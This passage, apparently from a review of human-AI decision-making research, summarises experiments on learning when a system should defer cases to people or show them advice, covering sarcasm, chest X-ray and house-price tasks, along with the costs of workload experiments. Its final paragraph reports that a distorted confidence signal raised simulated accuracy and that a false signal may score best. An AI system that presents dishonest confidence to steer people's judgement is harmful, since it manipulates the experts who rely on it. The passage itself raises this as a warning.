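The first experiment used simulated people. Gao and colleagues fitted a published model of behaviour to over 30,000 interactions in which participants gave an answer, saw the machine's advice and could then revise. The baseline was the policy that scored best overall at each consultation penalty, chosen from a set of standard rules for deferring, presenting the advice and combining the answers. On a sarcasm recognition task with no penalty for consulting people, the baseline was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the policy based on the auditing algorithm's outcome model and 80.6% for the policy based on a neural network. With a penalty of 0.1 per consultation, their scores after subtracting the penalty were 77.6%, 77.9% and 79.2%, respectively. The neural network's policy consulted people on 9.9%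 of cases without the penalty and 4.7% with it. On a second task, about art, all three methods scored within 0.1 points of one another.

The second experiment used real readings by 159 radiologists from Collab-CXR, the chest X-ray collection that Sun and colleagues used. The policy could choose the machine alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the machine's help. The score was one minus the distance between the reported probability and the correct label. With no penalty for consulting a radiologist, the learned policy scored 0.795 on one finding and 0.768 on another, against 0.771 and 0.743 for the best single action. With a penalty of 0.02, it involved radiologists in 54% of the readings for the first finding and 1.5% for the second, and its average lead was 0.028. At penalties of 0.1 or more, both policies used only the machine. The test set held only 65 X-rays, so the leads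 are uncertain.

The third experiment used 437 people's estimates of house prices and simulated their revisions with a model fitted to their answers. The policy could use a person's first estimate, use either of two machine estimates, or ask the person for a revision with one of six kinds of help. Its average error was 10.5% of the price, compared with 13.4% for always using the better machine. It asked for a revision in under 3% of cases. When the penalty for requesting revisions was high enough that it never asked for one, the error was still 10.6%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from choosing among existing estimates, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of influencing people.

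#### Workload and retraining

Gao and colleagues' outcome model lets a person's answer depend on the case and on the signal shown, but not on how many other cases she receives. The cost c can partly correct for this omission. At the optimal rate in the running example, each additional deferred case causes 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 errors among the expert's other cases, so the designer might set c to 0.1. If the log comes from a period at the optimal rate, the expert's error rate in it is 20%. The policy then defers a case when the machine's error probability is at least 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which gives the optimal deferral rate of 40%. But if the log comes from a period when 80% of cases were deferred, her error rate in it is 30%, and the same cost leads to a deferral rate of 20%. The designer also needs to know k to set the cost, so the workload experiment is still necessary.

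The method learns offline from a log that one fixed policy produced, with a fixed mix of cases. Gao and colleagues do not analyse what happens if a designer deploys the learned policy, collects a new log and learns again. Even the first repetition would be a problem, because a policy that always takes the best action produces a log with no coverage of the other actions. The designer would have to keep taking those actions occasionally.

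### The price of experiments

Trying every policy on people is impractical. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the set of ways to disclose a machine's assessment has infinitely many dimensions, so they estimate people's response once and calculate the best policy from it. Testing even a few policies takes many judgements. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, planned for 2,000 people to judge eight statements under each policy, which comes to 80,000 judgements for the five policies they eventually tested. A hospital with six radiologists can't run a trial that large, and any policy it tested would affect patients' care.

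Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give several reasons why a company may refuse to randomise, including harm to users and the loss of value to its customers. Their example is a lender who would have to assign interest rates at random to learn how the rates affect repayment. They note that regulation currently rules this out.

The number of errors a workload experiment adds depends heavily on whether it raises or lowers the expert's load. Suppose the system handles 10,000 cases a day and runs at the stable deferral rate of 53.3%. A day at 80% would cause about 710 additional errors. Moving to the optimal policy saves 89 errors a day, so it would take eight days to make up for each day of the experiment. A trial at 40% would save 89 errors a day from the start if the expert tires with k = 0.25, and would add only 44 a day if her accuracy is fixed. The designer learns the slope either way, and a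 lighter load is also easier to ask of the expert.

The lighter load is a poor first choice if she might be losing practice, as in the example with two stable policies. In that example, her skill declines over months and doesn't recover as soon as the trial ends. Retraining in half steps and drawing policies at random each week also vary the load, but the designer doesn't control the direction, so some weeks may overload her.

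Experiments on messages put less strain on experts, but the messages may be dishonest. In Gao and colleagues' sarcasm task, showing a distorted version of the machine's confidence raised the simulated participants' accuracy from 72.2% to 73.3%. A designer who is free to choose any signal may therefore find that a false one works best. Gao and colleagues warn that their framework could manipulate people's judgement or increase their reliance on the machine, and call for transparency and auditing. A false signal may also stop working once experts notice it, and a log collected before then would not show the change.
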